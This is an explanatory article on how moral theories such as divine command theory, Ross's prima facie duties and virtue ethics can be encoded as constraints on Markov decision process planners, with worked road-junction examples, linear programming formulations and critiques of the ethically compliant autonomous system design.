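# Encoding moral theories as constraints on the policies of a planner

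## Background: Markov decision processes and three moral theories

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that works out what a machine should do over many steps to complete a task, such as which roads a car should take to reach an office. A plan can be excellent for the task but morally bad. One way to prevent this is to leave the task objective unchanged and add a separate moral test, so that the planner takes the best plan that passes. The best-known design of this kind is the ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS). *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) applies it to simulated cars and presents tests based on three moral theories: divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics.

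Philosophers state these theories in prose for people, but a planner can only use conditions on numbers. It is not obvious how much of a theory this translation preserves, and judging that takes some familiarity with both moral philosophy and planning.

### How a planner represents a task

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the early 1950s. It has five parts. The states are the situations the machine can be in, and the actions are the things it can do. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The rewards are numbers that measure how good or bad each step is for the task. The start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state.

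"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. If a past event matters, such as a promise, the designer has to include it in the state, or the model can't take it into account.

In a small invented example, a car has to get from home to an office. School Street is the shorter route, but children crowd the roadside on one morning in five. The ring road is longer and has no pedestrians. The reward for each step is minus the number of minutes it takes.

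| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | take School Street | School Street, quiet (0.8) or School Street, crowded (0.2) | 0 |
| Home | take the ring road | Ring road (1) | 0 |
| School Street, quiet | keep speed | Office (1) | −4 |
| School Street, crowded | keep speed | Close pass (1) | −4 |
| School Street, crowded | slow down | Office (1) | −8 |
| Close pass | drive on | Office (1) | 0 |
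| Ring road | drive on | Office (1) | −7 |
| Office | stay | Office (1) | 0 |

"Close pass" is the state in which the car has just passed the children at full speed. The start distribution is trivial because the car always starts at home.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, either outright or with set probabilities. Unlike a route, it also covers states the car may never reach. For example, a policy that takes the ring road still includes an instruction for a crowded School Street. To compare policies, the planner reduces a stream of rewards to one number using a discount factor, γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward *n* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *n*. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards.

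Take γ = 0.9. Turning out of the drive costs no time in itself, and the minutes on the road come one step later, so they count at nine tenths. From home, the three sensible policies have these values:

- School Street, never slowing down: 0.9 × (0.8 × −4 + 0.2 × −4) = −3.6
- School Street, slowing down for the crowd: 0.9 × (0.8 × −4 + 0.2 × −8) = −4.32
- Ring road: 0.9 × −7 = −6.3

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in every state. Its value function, V\*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

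V\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)]

Here T is the transition probability and R is the reward. An action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The optimal value of a state is the value of its best action. A solver can find an optimal policy with a linear program over occupancy measures, which give the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state.

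So the best policy for the task drives past the children at full speed. This saves four minutes on one morning in five, and the rewards include no penalty for it. Every number in the model would be the same if parked bicycles stood where the children are. The driving model of Svegliato and colleagues is larger but has the same structure. Its road states record the road, its type, whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy, and the car's speed, while the rewards reflect only time. They call such a model amoral, meaning only that any moral information the system has must come from somewhere else.

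### Three answers to what makes an act right

Under divine command theory, acts are right or wrong because of what God commands. Wainwright and Jeffrey distinguish two versions in *Morality and Religion*. In the universal version, God's commands account for all moral facts, including what is good and bad. In the restricted version, which the philosopher Robert Adams pioneered, they account only for obligation, and goodness consists in resembling God.

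The restriction helps Adams answer an old objection, which descends from Plato's *Euthyphro*, that if commands alone settle what is right, cruelty would have been a duty had God commanded it. Adams can reply that a supremely good God could not command gratuitous cruelty, but only because, on his account, God's goodness does not itself rest on a command. He also allows that a good God might issue different ritual commands in different possible worlds, so nobody could deduce the full list of commands from God's goodness alone. Philip Quinn, whose work Svegliato and colleagues cite for divine command theory, is another modern defender of it.

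W. D. Ross developed the theory of prima facie duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts the notion of a prima facie duty as its most innovative element. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) listed duties of fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, without claiming that the list was complete. An act of one of these kinds would be our duty if it had no other morally significant feature, but most acts do have others. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and who could instead help accident victims, faces two prima facie duties, and what that person ought to do depends on the whole nature of the situation.

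Ross denied that the right act is simply whichever does more good. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, he thought we should keep the promise; only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. Even when breaking a promise is justified, he wrote, we feel compunction and recognize a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down.

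Virtue ethics starts from character. Its modern revival dates from the late 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) singles out Elizabeth Anscombe's article "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), which expressed a growing dissatisfaction with deontological and utilitarian theories. In this tradition, a virtue is a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for certain reasons. A shopkeeper who deals honestly only for fear of being caught does not have the virtue of honesty. The virtuous person also needs practical wisdom, the capacity, usually gained through experience, to see which features of a situation matter most.

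In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse turned this into an account of right action, on which an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the same situation. She made an exception for tragic dilemmas, where even a virtuous person's act may be too terrible to count as right. Some virtue ethicists do not want such an account. Talbot Brewer, following Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre, holds that "right" and "wrong" in their current use presuppose a framework of divine or moral law, and that virtue ethics does better without them.

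In the School Street example, all three theories could well favour slowing down, but for different reasons. The divine command theorist would say that God forbids endangering the innocent. Ross would say that the duty not to injure others is more pressing here than a promise to be at work by nine, and Hursthouse would say that a considerate and sensible driver would slow down. These differences become apparent when the case changes, for example if the car is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. Ross would then weigh the duties again, while a divine command theorist would have to ask what exactly God forbade and whether the command has exceptions.

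Svegliato and colleagues classify divine command theory and virtue ethics as monistic and absolutist, meaning that each has a single basic standard that nothing overrides. They classify prima facie duties as pluralistic and nonabsolutist. This classification fits Ross's theory of prima facie duties exactly, but it fits virtue ethics less well, because conflicts between virtues, such as honesty and kindness when the truth will hurt, are a persistent problem in the literature.

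### A theory and a decision procedure

A moral theory explains why acts are right, which is different from giving a procedure for choosing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* credits R. Eugene Bales (1971) with this distinction between criteria of right and decision procedures, which can differ even within one theory. Toby Ord's essay *Beyond Action* discusses how the classical utilitarians answered the charge that their theory defeats itself. They replied that a consequentialist who judges acts by their results need not decide by calculating results if another way of deciding turns out better.

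A planner needs only a moral theory's decision procedure. The planner has to return a policy, so a moral test for it is a function that labels each policy moral or immoral. Two theories that reject the same policies are the same test for the planner. This makes translating moral theories into constraints seem manageable, since it doesn't require settling the disputes about God, self-evidence and character.

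Proponents of two of the three theories have doubted that any such procedure exists. Ross held that the general principles of duty are self-evident but that no principle takes us from them to a verdict on a particular act. He compared reaching that verdict to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody does by adding up the poem's merits and defects. Early in the revival of virtue ethics, many of its proponents went further. They denied that ethics could consist of rules that both settle the right act in every case and can be understood and applied correctly by a person without virtue. A planner has no virtue, so someone else still has to exercise judgement. In an ECAS, the developer does this beforehand by choosing the forbidden states, the penalties or the people whose conduct the machine should match.

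Uncertainty creates another gap between theory and procedure. In a well-known case from Frank Jackson (1991), a doctor, Jill, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will almost certainly relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. With a utility of 100 for a cure, 90 for relief and −100 for death, B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that a fully informed doctor would not choose it. A planner is always in Jill's position because it has only probabilities. Ross (1930), however, used "right" to mean the act that an omniscient agent would see to be the duty, and he rejected the evidence-based notion as an unsatisfactory compromise. Any test that applies his theory to expected outcomes therefore departs somewhat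 from his text.

### Can rival theories share one model?

Philosophers asked a version of this question before planning researchers did. Standard decision theory, which says to choose the option with the highest expected utility, has an obvious affinity with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) ask whether the theory is biased towards consequentialism. They conclude that plausible versions of the other ethical theories fit the standard model, though some variants fit less easily. The model is therefore not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily neutral either. *What Would Lewis Do?*, an essay on the philosopher David Lewis, places them among the more optimistic writers on the matter, with Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) on the other side.

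A utility function can also represent the other theories, because utility can stand for the strength of the reasons to choose an outcome rather than the outcome's goodness. The description of an outcome can include the act itself, who did it and from what motive. A broken promise can then lower an outcome's utility even when nobody is worse off.

Absolute prohibitions are harder to express as utilities. If the forbidden act has a finite negative utility, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, but if the utility is infinitely negative, even the smallest chance of the act outweighs every other consideration. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, instead keeps prohibitions out of the utilities with a model called Filtered Maximization, which screens acts by their standing with respect to duty. An ECAS similarly keeps its moral test separate from the rewards, so no amount of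 time saved can outweigh a prohibition. Small chances remain a problem, because the test must still specify how probable a forbidden outcome has to be before a policy fails. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, sees more promise in expected value and sets out to combine it with ethical theory.

*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* also raises a worry that adjusting the numbers cannot remove. A model that correctly identifies which acts are right may still lose or distort the motivation behind a non-consequentialist theory and the way its adherents think. How much this matters depends on the theory. A model of Ross's theory can leave out motives, because he insisted that our duty is to do certain acts, not to do them from certain motives, but a model must include them to represent a virtue ethicist's view that honesty consists partly in acting for honest reasons.

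### Four questions about a translation

Svegliato and colleagues call their encodings simplified and acknowledge that they may not capture every nuance of the theories. Asking the same four questions about each encoding helps show which nuances it misses. These questions were devised for this reference.

One way to test a constraint is to check whether it permits the same acts as the theory it is meant to encode. None of the three theories comes with a full list of verdicts, so the comparison can't be complete, but it can cover clear cases. For example, Ross plainly thought one should miss a trivial appointment to help at a serious accident, so a constraint that forbids this does not encode his theory.

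A faithful constraint treats risk and conflicts between duties as the theory does. Two constraints can agree whenever only one duty applies and everything is certain, but differ in other cases. For example, taking School Street brings a 0.2 chance of meeting the crowd. Someone has to decide whether that chance already counts against choosing the road, or whether only the driver's conduct on arrival matters.

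A list of constraints does not preserve the moral theory's reasons for them. If a developer forbids the car from passing close to the children, the constraint is the same whether the motive was to protect the children or the car's paintwork. This makes no difference to what the car does in the cases the developer foresaw, but anyone extending the list to a new situation has to know why the existing constraints are on it.

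An encoding can be judged by whether its content comes from the source the moral theory names. For a divine command theorist, that source is God's commands; for Ross, it is careful reflection on our moral convictions; for Hursthouse, it is the character of a virtuous agent. A developer could copy a list of forbidden states from scripture or from the highway code, and the solver would treat both lists the same way.

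## How the planner adds a moral test to its task

An ECAS has three parts, which Svegliato and colleagues write as ⟨D, E, ρ⟩. D is the task model, for example an MDP. E is the ethical context, the moral information a developer supplies apart from the task, such as a list of states the machine must not enter. The moral principle, ρ (rho), is the test that labels each policy moral or immoral, given E. The planner then looks for the best task policy that passes:

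maximize V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

Svegliato and colleagues call the planner's solution with the moral test the optimal moral policy, and its solution without the test the optimal amoral policy. The two can be the same, for instance when the fastest road is also safe.

Svegliato and colleagues accept that an ECAS can still cause harm if its task model, principle or ethical context is wrong. If a car's ethical context covers pedestrians but not wildlife, they want the owner's manual to include that limitation.

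The design first appeared in 2020 in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein. In that version, an engineer chose the task model and an ethicist chose the ethical context. In the 2021 version, one developer does both. The accompanying software library, *morality*, keeps the task and the ethics in separate objects, so a developer could replace either one without changing the other. Its example builds the task object from a map of a small grid and the ethics object from a list of three state numbers, then passes both to a single solving function.

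### A junction with two roads

The School Street example has more states than are needed to show the algebra, so here is a smaller invented one. A car starts at a junction, J, and must reach a goal, G. If it takes the short road, it sometimes ends up in a crowded street, H.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J (junction) | short | G (0.8) or H (0.2) | −5 |
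| J (junction) | long | G (1) | −8 |
| H (crowded street) | drive on | G (1) | 0 |
| G (goal) | stay | G (1) | 0 |

The discount factor is 0.9. The car has no option of slowing down in H, so the only moral question is whether it should risk being there. Let *x* be the probability that the policy takes the short road. The value of the policy from J is then

−5*x* − 8(1 − *x*) = −8 + 3*x*

This is highest at *x* = 1, where it equals −5, so the optimal amoral policy always takes the short road. Under that policy, one trip in five goes through the crowd.

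### Why the moral test stays out of the rewards

Svegliato and colleagues object to the alternative of subtracting a penalty *p* from the reward whenever the car enters H. They argue that a small change to a planner's objective can change its behaviour a great deal, and that a single objective forces the developer to convert moral considerations into the units of the task, although the two may have no common measure.

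The junction shows both problems. With the penalty included, the short road is worth −5 − 0.2*p*, and the long road is still worth −8. The car therefore always takes the short road when *p* is below 15 and never takes it when *p* is above 15. A developer who raised the penalty from 1 to 14 would see no change and might conclude that the penalty did not work. The threshold also depends on travel times. If a new bridge cuts the short road from 5 minutes to 4, the threshold rises to 20, and a penalty of 16 no longer keeps the car out of the crowd, even though the crowd has not changed. With a separate test that forbids any risk of H, the car takes the long road with or without the bridge.

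A penalty of 1,000 would do the same. When a prohibition is absolute and the model is small, a developer can usually find a penalty large enough to reproduce it. The advantage of the separate test is that nobody has to work out how large the penalty must be, or do so again each time the task changes.

### Governors that check one action at a time

Researchers had already separated ethics from the task before 2020. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor (2008) is a component that checks, while a robot is running, whether an action is required, permitted or prohibited. Other researchers have used governors in robots for elder care and for keeping people physically safe. Svegliato and colleagues call the approach myopic because a governor evaluates only the robot's immediate reaction at each step.

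Suppose a governor at the junction forbids any action that is harmful in itself. Turning into the short road harms nobody, so the governor permits it. On one trip in five the car then arrives in H, where driving on is the only action left. An ECAS takes the 0.2 chance of H into account before the car leaves J. To do the same, a governor would need a model of what follows each action, which would make it a planner. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that machine ethics should deal with sequences of actions under uncertainty, and they too build on an MDP.

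One advantage of governors is that they can react to the crowd in front of the car, whereas the planner's verdict depends on the accuracy of its estimate that a crowd will be there one time in five.

### Norms with weights

The closest alternative that does plan ahead is in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017). It writes each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", and gives it a positive weight for its importance. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm incurs a penalty equal to its weight, discounted like a reward. The algorithm looks for a policy that satisfies the norms with the lowest expected penalty for suspensions.

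The planner needs to be able to suspend norms because some sets of norms are impossible to obey. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot might be required to keep every room clean at all times, in a home where a person keeps making messes and the robot's battery runs down. Every policy has zero probability of obeying that norm, so a planner that only maximized the probability of obedience would rank a diligent policy no higher than an idle one. If the planner can suspend the norm, the robot vacuums for as long as it can, then stops to recharge.

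In the simulations, the norms have weights of 1 for cleaning, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans. When there is broken glass on the floor, a person enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty is 200, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario, it can warn the person instead, at the risk of interrupting a phone call. The robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass there, because the penalty for doing so is 103.96.

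Svegliato and colleagues say Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is specific to norms and so cannot represent theories such as utilitarianism. They also say it cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, because real-valued weights define both the task and the ethics. This second criticism is too strong in general. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that their algorithm mainly computes a restriction on actions, so a developer can add a separate reward maximizer and still give the norms priority. But the criticism does apply to the vacuum robot, whose cleaning task is the norm with the lowest weight.

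In the phone-call scenario, the robot's choice also depends on the discount factor, which few people setting the weights would expect. Of the 103.96, exactly 100 is the penalty for leaving the floor dirty for ever, at weight 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.995, the same sum would come to about 204. Vacuuming would then carry the smaller penalty, and the robot would damage itself rather than leave the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. The same question applies to an ECAS, because its solver also works with quantities that discount later events.

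### The linear program

To solve the ECAS problem, the planner adds the moral test to the linear program over occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(*s*, *a*) is the sum, over all time steps *t*, of the probability that the machine is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*, multiplied by γ^*t*. If γ is 0.9, a machine that is certain to start in a state counts as 1 for that state, and a 0.2 chance of being there one step later counts as 0.18.

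With these quantities the expected value of a policy becomes a simple sum, in which each occupancy measure multiplies the expected reward of its action. The planner's problem is then:

maximize Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

subject to

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′

μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a

c(μ), the moral constraint

Without its last line, this is the standard "dual" linear program for an MDP, which dates to Alan Manne's work in 1960. (The "primal" program solves for the values of states instead.) The equation is a flow constraint. Its left side is the total occupancy of a state, and its right side counts the two ways of reaching that state: starting there, with probability *d*, or arriving from a previous state one step later, which is why γ appears. The inequality rules out negative occupancies.

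The objective printed in the ECAS papers omits the transition probabilities T, presumably by mistake. The omission would matter to anyone who copied the formula. At the junction, the short road has two possible next states, each with reward −5. Adding the two rewards without weighting them by their probabilities gives −10, which would make the long road look better for the task.

Worked through for the junction, the flow constraint gives every occupancy measure in terms of *x*. The car starts at J and never returns, so μ(J, short) = *x* and μ(J, long) = 1 − *x*. It can reach H only by the short road, one step later, so the occupancy of H is 0.9 × 0.2*x* = 0.18*x*. For G, the constraint reads

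μ(G) = 0.9 [0.8*x* + (1 − *x*) + 0.18*x* + μ(G)]

which gives μ(G) = 9 − 0.18*x*. The four measures add up to 10, as they must, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on comes to 10. The objective is −8 + 3*x*, the same as before.

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state, but under a moral constraint, a policy that does better from one state may do worse from another. The general definition leaves open how to choose between such policies. The linear program weights the states by the start distribution, so it finds the policy that is best on average over the machine's possible starting states.

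To recover a policy from the solution, the planner divides each action's occupancy measure in a state by the total for that state, which gives the probability of taking that action there. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein give a shortcut, which is to take the action with the largest occupancy measure. This works when the best policy always takes the same action in a given state, but it can fail when the best policy chooses randomly among actions, which moral constraints sometimes require.

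### Constrained Markov decision processes

Suppose the moral constraint limits the occupancy of H to at most 0.135. Then 0.18*x* ≤ 0.135, so *x* can be at most 0.75. The best permitted policy takes the short road with probability 0.75 and has a value of −5.75. The shortcut would turn this into a policy that always takes the short road, since 0.75 is more than 0.25. The occupancy of H would then be 0.18, which breaks the constraint.

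When the moral constraint limits weighted sums of occupancy measures, the ECAS problem is a constrained MDP whose costs have a moral interpretation. A constrained MDP is an MDP with upper limits on the expected totals of one or more costs. Such problems were studied long before the ECAS, and Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment. The solution methods are therefore well understood. The contribution of Svegliato and colleagues is to derive the constraints from moral theories and to give developers a way to specify them.

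Linear programming theory also qualifies the argument against penalties. At a penalty of exactly 15, the two roads tie and every mixture of them is optimal, including the three-in-four mixture that the cap produces. A solver that handles the cap finds this exchange rate as a by-product. So a developer who sets a cap still trades minutes against risk, but without stating the rate, and only an absolute prohibition avoids the trade.

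Svegliato and colleagues call a moral principle linear if its constraint is linear in the occupancy measures, and nonlinear otherwise. Their principles for divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics are all linear, but they suggest that utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear ones. Standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can handle linear principles.

An ordinary moral principle can be nonlinear. Someone might think it wrong to let a random draw decide whether a car goes near a crowd. At the junction, this principle requires *x*(1 − *x*) = 0. The left side is a product of two occupancy measures, and only *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 satisfy the equation. Combined with the cap of 0.135, the principle leaves only the long road. It lowers the best value from −5.75 to −8, and the solver can no longer treat the permitted policies as one continuous range.

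### Realizability and the price of morality

An ECAS is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. Under a total ban on H, the junction system is realizable because the long road avoids H. If roadworks closed that road, every policy would risk H and the system would be unrealizable. The developer would then have to rethink the model or the ethics.

For realizable systems, Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as

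ψ = ‖V^π\*ρ − V^π\*‖∞

where π\*ρ is the optimal moral policy and π\* the optimal amoral one. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest absolute difference over all states. Under a total ban on H, the car's value at J falls from −5 to −8 and its values at H and G stay at 0, so the price is 3. Under the cap of 0.135 it is 0.75. In the 2020 demonstration, a simulated robot that had to be quiet and keep its distance from people in a library paid a price of 12.7, or 15.2%.

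Nashed and colleagues considered using the mean, median or sum of the differences instead of the maximum. They kept the maximum because it is conservative and because an average could hide a large loss in a few states. A drawback is that the largest loss may occur in a state the machine never enters.

### States the policy never reaches

Svegliato and colleagues state as a theorem that any moral principle can be expressed as a constraint on occupancy measures. Their proof sketch recovers the policy from the occupancy measures by division and substitutes it into the principle. But if the policy never reaches a state, all the occupancy measures there are zero, so the division is zero by zero and undefined. A counterexample to the theorem follows directly from the definitions.

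The junction example can be extended with a depot, K, from which the car can take a lane to H, with reward −2, or an avenue to G, with reward −12. The car never starts at K and no action leads there, so under the flow constraint the occupancy measures of both actions at K must be zero. Suppose a moral principle forbids a policy from choosing, in any state, reachable or not, an action that could lead to H. Of two policies that both take the long road at J, one that would take the avenue at K satisfies the principle, while one that would take the lane violates it. Both policies have the same occupancy measures, which are 1 for the long road, 9 for G and 0 for everything else. Any constraint on occupancy measures must therefore allow both policies or rule out both, so none can express this principle.

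The example is realistic. The principle that Svegliato and colleagues use for divine command theory applies to every state in the same way, but the constraint they derive from it applies only to states the policy visits.

If the car starts at J and the model is accurate, the gap doesn't change what the car does, but it does affect the two properties just defined. If the avenue is closed, every policy fails the principle because of its instruction for K. The system is then unrealizable by definition, but the linear program still returns the long road. If the avenue is open, the price of morality under the principle is 10, the difference between −12 and −2 at K, although the car loses only 3 on any trip it actually makes.

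The developer can fix this in two simple ways. One is to restrict the principle to states the policy can reach, which is all the linear program enforces anyway. The other is to give every state a small probability of being the starting state. Each state's total occupancy measure is then positive, so the division is always defined and the theorem holds, but the changed start distribution also affects the objective and any cap on expected totals.

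The more faithful repair depends on the moral theory. If wrongness belongs to acts, a bad instruction that the car never carries out wrongs nobody. Virtue ethicists hold that morality is partly about dispositions, so for them what an agent would do at the depot is part of its character even if it never goes there. There is also a practical reason for caution, since a tow truck might leave the car at K despite the model, and the linear program provides no moral check on what the car does next.

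### When the planner cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the planner always knows the current state. Svegliato and colleagues say that a developer could instead use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner receives only observations that reveal more or less about the state. The planner's policy then depends on the history of observations or on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

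This makes optimal planning much harder. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) cites a 1999 result that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. Researchers therefore often consider only policies with finite memory, but finding the best of those is still NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The definition of an ECAS can be extended to a POMDP fairly easily, but a developer could seldom expect to find the exact optimal moral policy.

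The moral test also needs to account for sensor error. If the car at the junction has a camera that detects a crowd 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a crowd when the camera shows a clear street is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. A test that forbids any chance of H still rules out the short road, while one with a tolerance might allow it. Since sensors are rarely perfect, an absolute prohibition on hidden states will often rule out almost everything useful.

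The planner may also be uncertain about the ethics. An ECAS takes the ethical context as a fixed input. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) instead make the true ethical utility function part of a POMDP's hidden state and have the agent maximize it. Their design puts ethics into the objective, which Svegliato and colleagues want to avoid.

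One of their test cases, a deliberately absurd one from Stuart Armstrong, shows an advantage of each design. A robot doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and anything else earns 0. At even odds with no further information, killing has an expected reward of 1.5 and baking 0.5. If the robot can first find out which is right without losing any reward, the expected reward rises to 2, so the optimal policy is to find out. An ECAS with a ban on killing would never kill, whatever the odds, but its moral test would give it no reason to find out whether the ban was right.

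## Divine command theory as a list of forbidden states

Svegliato and colleagues give divine command theory the simplest of their three encodings. The ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and a policy passes if none of its actions has any chance of moving the machine into one of them:

T(s, π(s), f) = 0, for every state s and every forbidden state f

In occupancy measures, this becomes

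T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0, for every state s, action a and forbidden state f

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So if an action could lead to a forbidden state, however rarely, its occupancy measure must be zero, which means the machine never takes it. The constraint is linear because the transition probabilities are fixed numbers.

In the junction example, let F contain only the crowded street, H. Only the short road can lead there, and it does so with probability 0.2, so the constraint is 0.2*x* = 0 and *x* must be 0. The result is the total ban on H considered earlier, with a value of −8 and a price of morality of 3.

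The rule prohibits only entering a forbidden state, so a car that starts its trip in H may drive on to the goal. But if the developer had modelled the crowded street as two consecutive blocks, a car starting in the first block would have no permitted way out, because driving into the second would count as entering a forbidden state.

### States that lead to trouble

The planner also avoids states from which no policy is certain to stay out of F, even if nobody has listed those states as forbidden. Suppose the city builds a third road from the junction to a square, Q. The drive to the square is harmless, but each exit from it has a 0.1 chance of leading to H. The moral constraint sets the occupancy measures of both exits to zero, so the total occupancy of Q is zero. The flow constraint requires that total to equal 0.9 times the occupancy measure of the third road, so that measure must be zero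 too.

The same argument applies repeatedly on a larger map. Once Q is closed, any state in which every action might lead to Q or H is closed too, and the closures can spread far back from the original danger. If they reach the starting state, the linear program has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues relate their rule to earlier planning research on dead ends, which are states from which a machine can no longer reach its goal.

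This useful behaviour comes from the linear program. The principle as defined also covers states the policy never reaches, so every policy fails simply because the square exists.

### Forbidding and requiring acts

Believers usually understand divine commands to be about what people do. The commands forbid theft, for example, and require people to honour their parents. A list of forbidden states doesn't mention acts, and it cannot require anything.

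In the School Street example, if the developer forbids the crowded street itself, the car has to take the ring road, at a value of −6.3. But a command not to endanger children presumably allows a driver to pass them slowly. The developer can encode this only because the model has a separate state, "Close pass", for having just passed the children at full speed. If the developer forbids that state instead, the car can take School Street and slow down when it meets the crowd, at a value of −4.32. Without "Close pass", both speeds would lead straight to the office, and the developer could not rule out one and allow the other by forbidding states.

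The price of morality is 4 for the ban on close passes and only 2.7 for the ban on the crowded street, even though the ban on close passes causes a much smaller loss when measured from home. This is because the price of morality is the largest loss in any state, and a car that has already met the crowd loses four minutes by slowing down.

To forbid an act more generally, a developer can add the machine's last action to the description of each state. The state "at the office" then splits into states such as "at the office, having kept speed" and "at the office, having slowed down". With ten actions, this could multiply the number of states by ten. It is simpler to list the forbidden pairs of states and actions and set μ(s, a) = 0 for each one. These constraints are still linear and need no extra states.

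Requiring an act takes more work than forbidding one. Suppose a household robot must telephone its owner's mother every day. If it hasn't called by noon, it hasn't violated the command, because it still has time. The state therefore has to include the hour and whether the robot has called, and the forbidden state is the one in which the day ends without a call. Without a deadline, the robot could postpone the call forever and never enter a forbidden state. An hourly clock and a yes-or-no record multiply the number of states by 48. If each attempt to call also has a one-in-ten chance of failing, even 24 attempts leave a tiny chance of not getting through, so no policy is certain to avoid the forbidden state. The developer would have to require only that the robot try to call.

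In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) represent acts directly. They designed a file format in which a person or company can record an ethical theory for a machine to reason with. The format has three layers: a template for ethical theories in general, a base theory such as utilitarianism or Christian divine command theory, and an instance for a particular person or organization. Each principle in a theory consists of a verdict (good or bad), the parties it applies to, and a short label for the kind of act.

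Their Christian theory has six principles: blasphemy, killing, adultery, theft and lying are bad, and respecting one's parents is good. They reduced the first four of the Ten Commandments to the ban on blasphemy, which drops the positive command to keep the sabbath. They left out coveting because it is a desire and not an action. Coveting would also be hard to represent in an MDP, because MDP states normally describe the machine's situation and not its desires.

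The format can record a positive command, but it contains no model of what follows from an act. A separate reasoner has to decide which acts fall under which label, and Rautenbach and Keet's test cases show how much depends on this. In one, a runaway train will kill five people unless a control system diverts it towards a single worker. They count diverting the train as killing and letting it run on as abstaining, so the system lets the five die. In another, an injured alcoholic asks her care robot for more drink. The commandments don't mention drunkenness, so the robot's manufacturer decides. In a third, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. Rautenbach and Keet find only the ban on lying relevant and conclude that the home should inform the police. This treats a ban on lying as a duty to report, but keeping quiet is not lying, and no commandment requires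 the report.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the long road at the junction has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to H. Both roads must now have an occupancy measure of zero, but the flow constraint requires the two measures to add up to 1, so the linear program has no solution and the system is unrealizable. A developer might well round a chance that small down to zero, which would make it morally permissible for the car to leave.

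Philosophers have found the same difficulty in absolutist theories, which contain prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways of applying such a prohibition to an act that might violate it. Forbidding the act whenever there is any chance of a violation rules out almost everything, since nearly anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten making. Forbidding it only when the violation is certain makes the prohibition pointless, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a probability threshold, above which the act is forbidden whatever the benefits and below which sufficiently good consequences can justify it.

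Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against thresholds with a case about two skiers. The skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots him first. The moral theory they consider allows killing a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat through no fault of their own. The person with the rifle can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

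If the threshold is 0.05 and each skier has an independent 0.04 chance of being innocent, the risk from each shot is below the threshold, so each is permissible. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 0.0784, so shooting both is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, then doing both should be acceptable.

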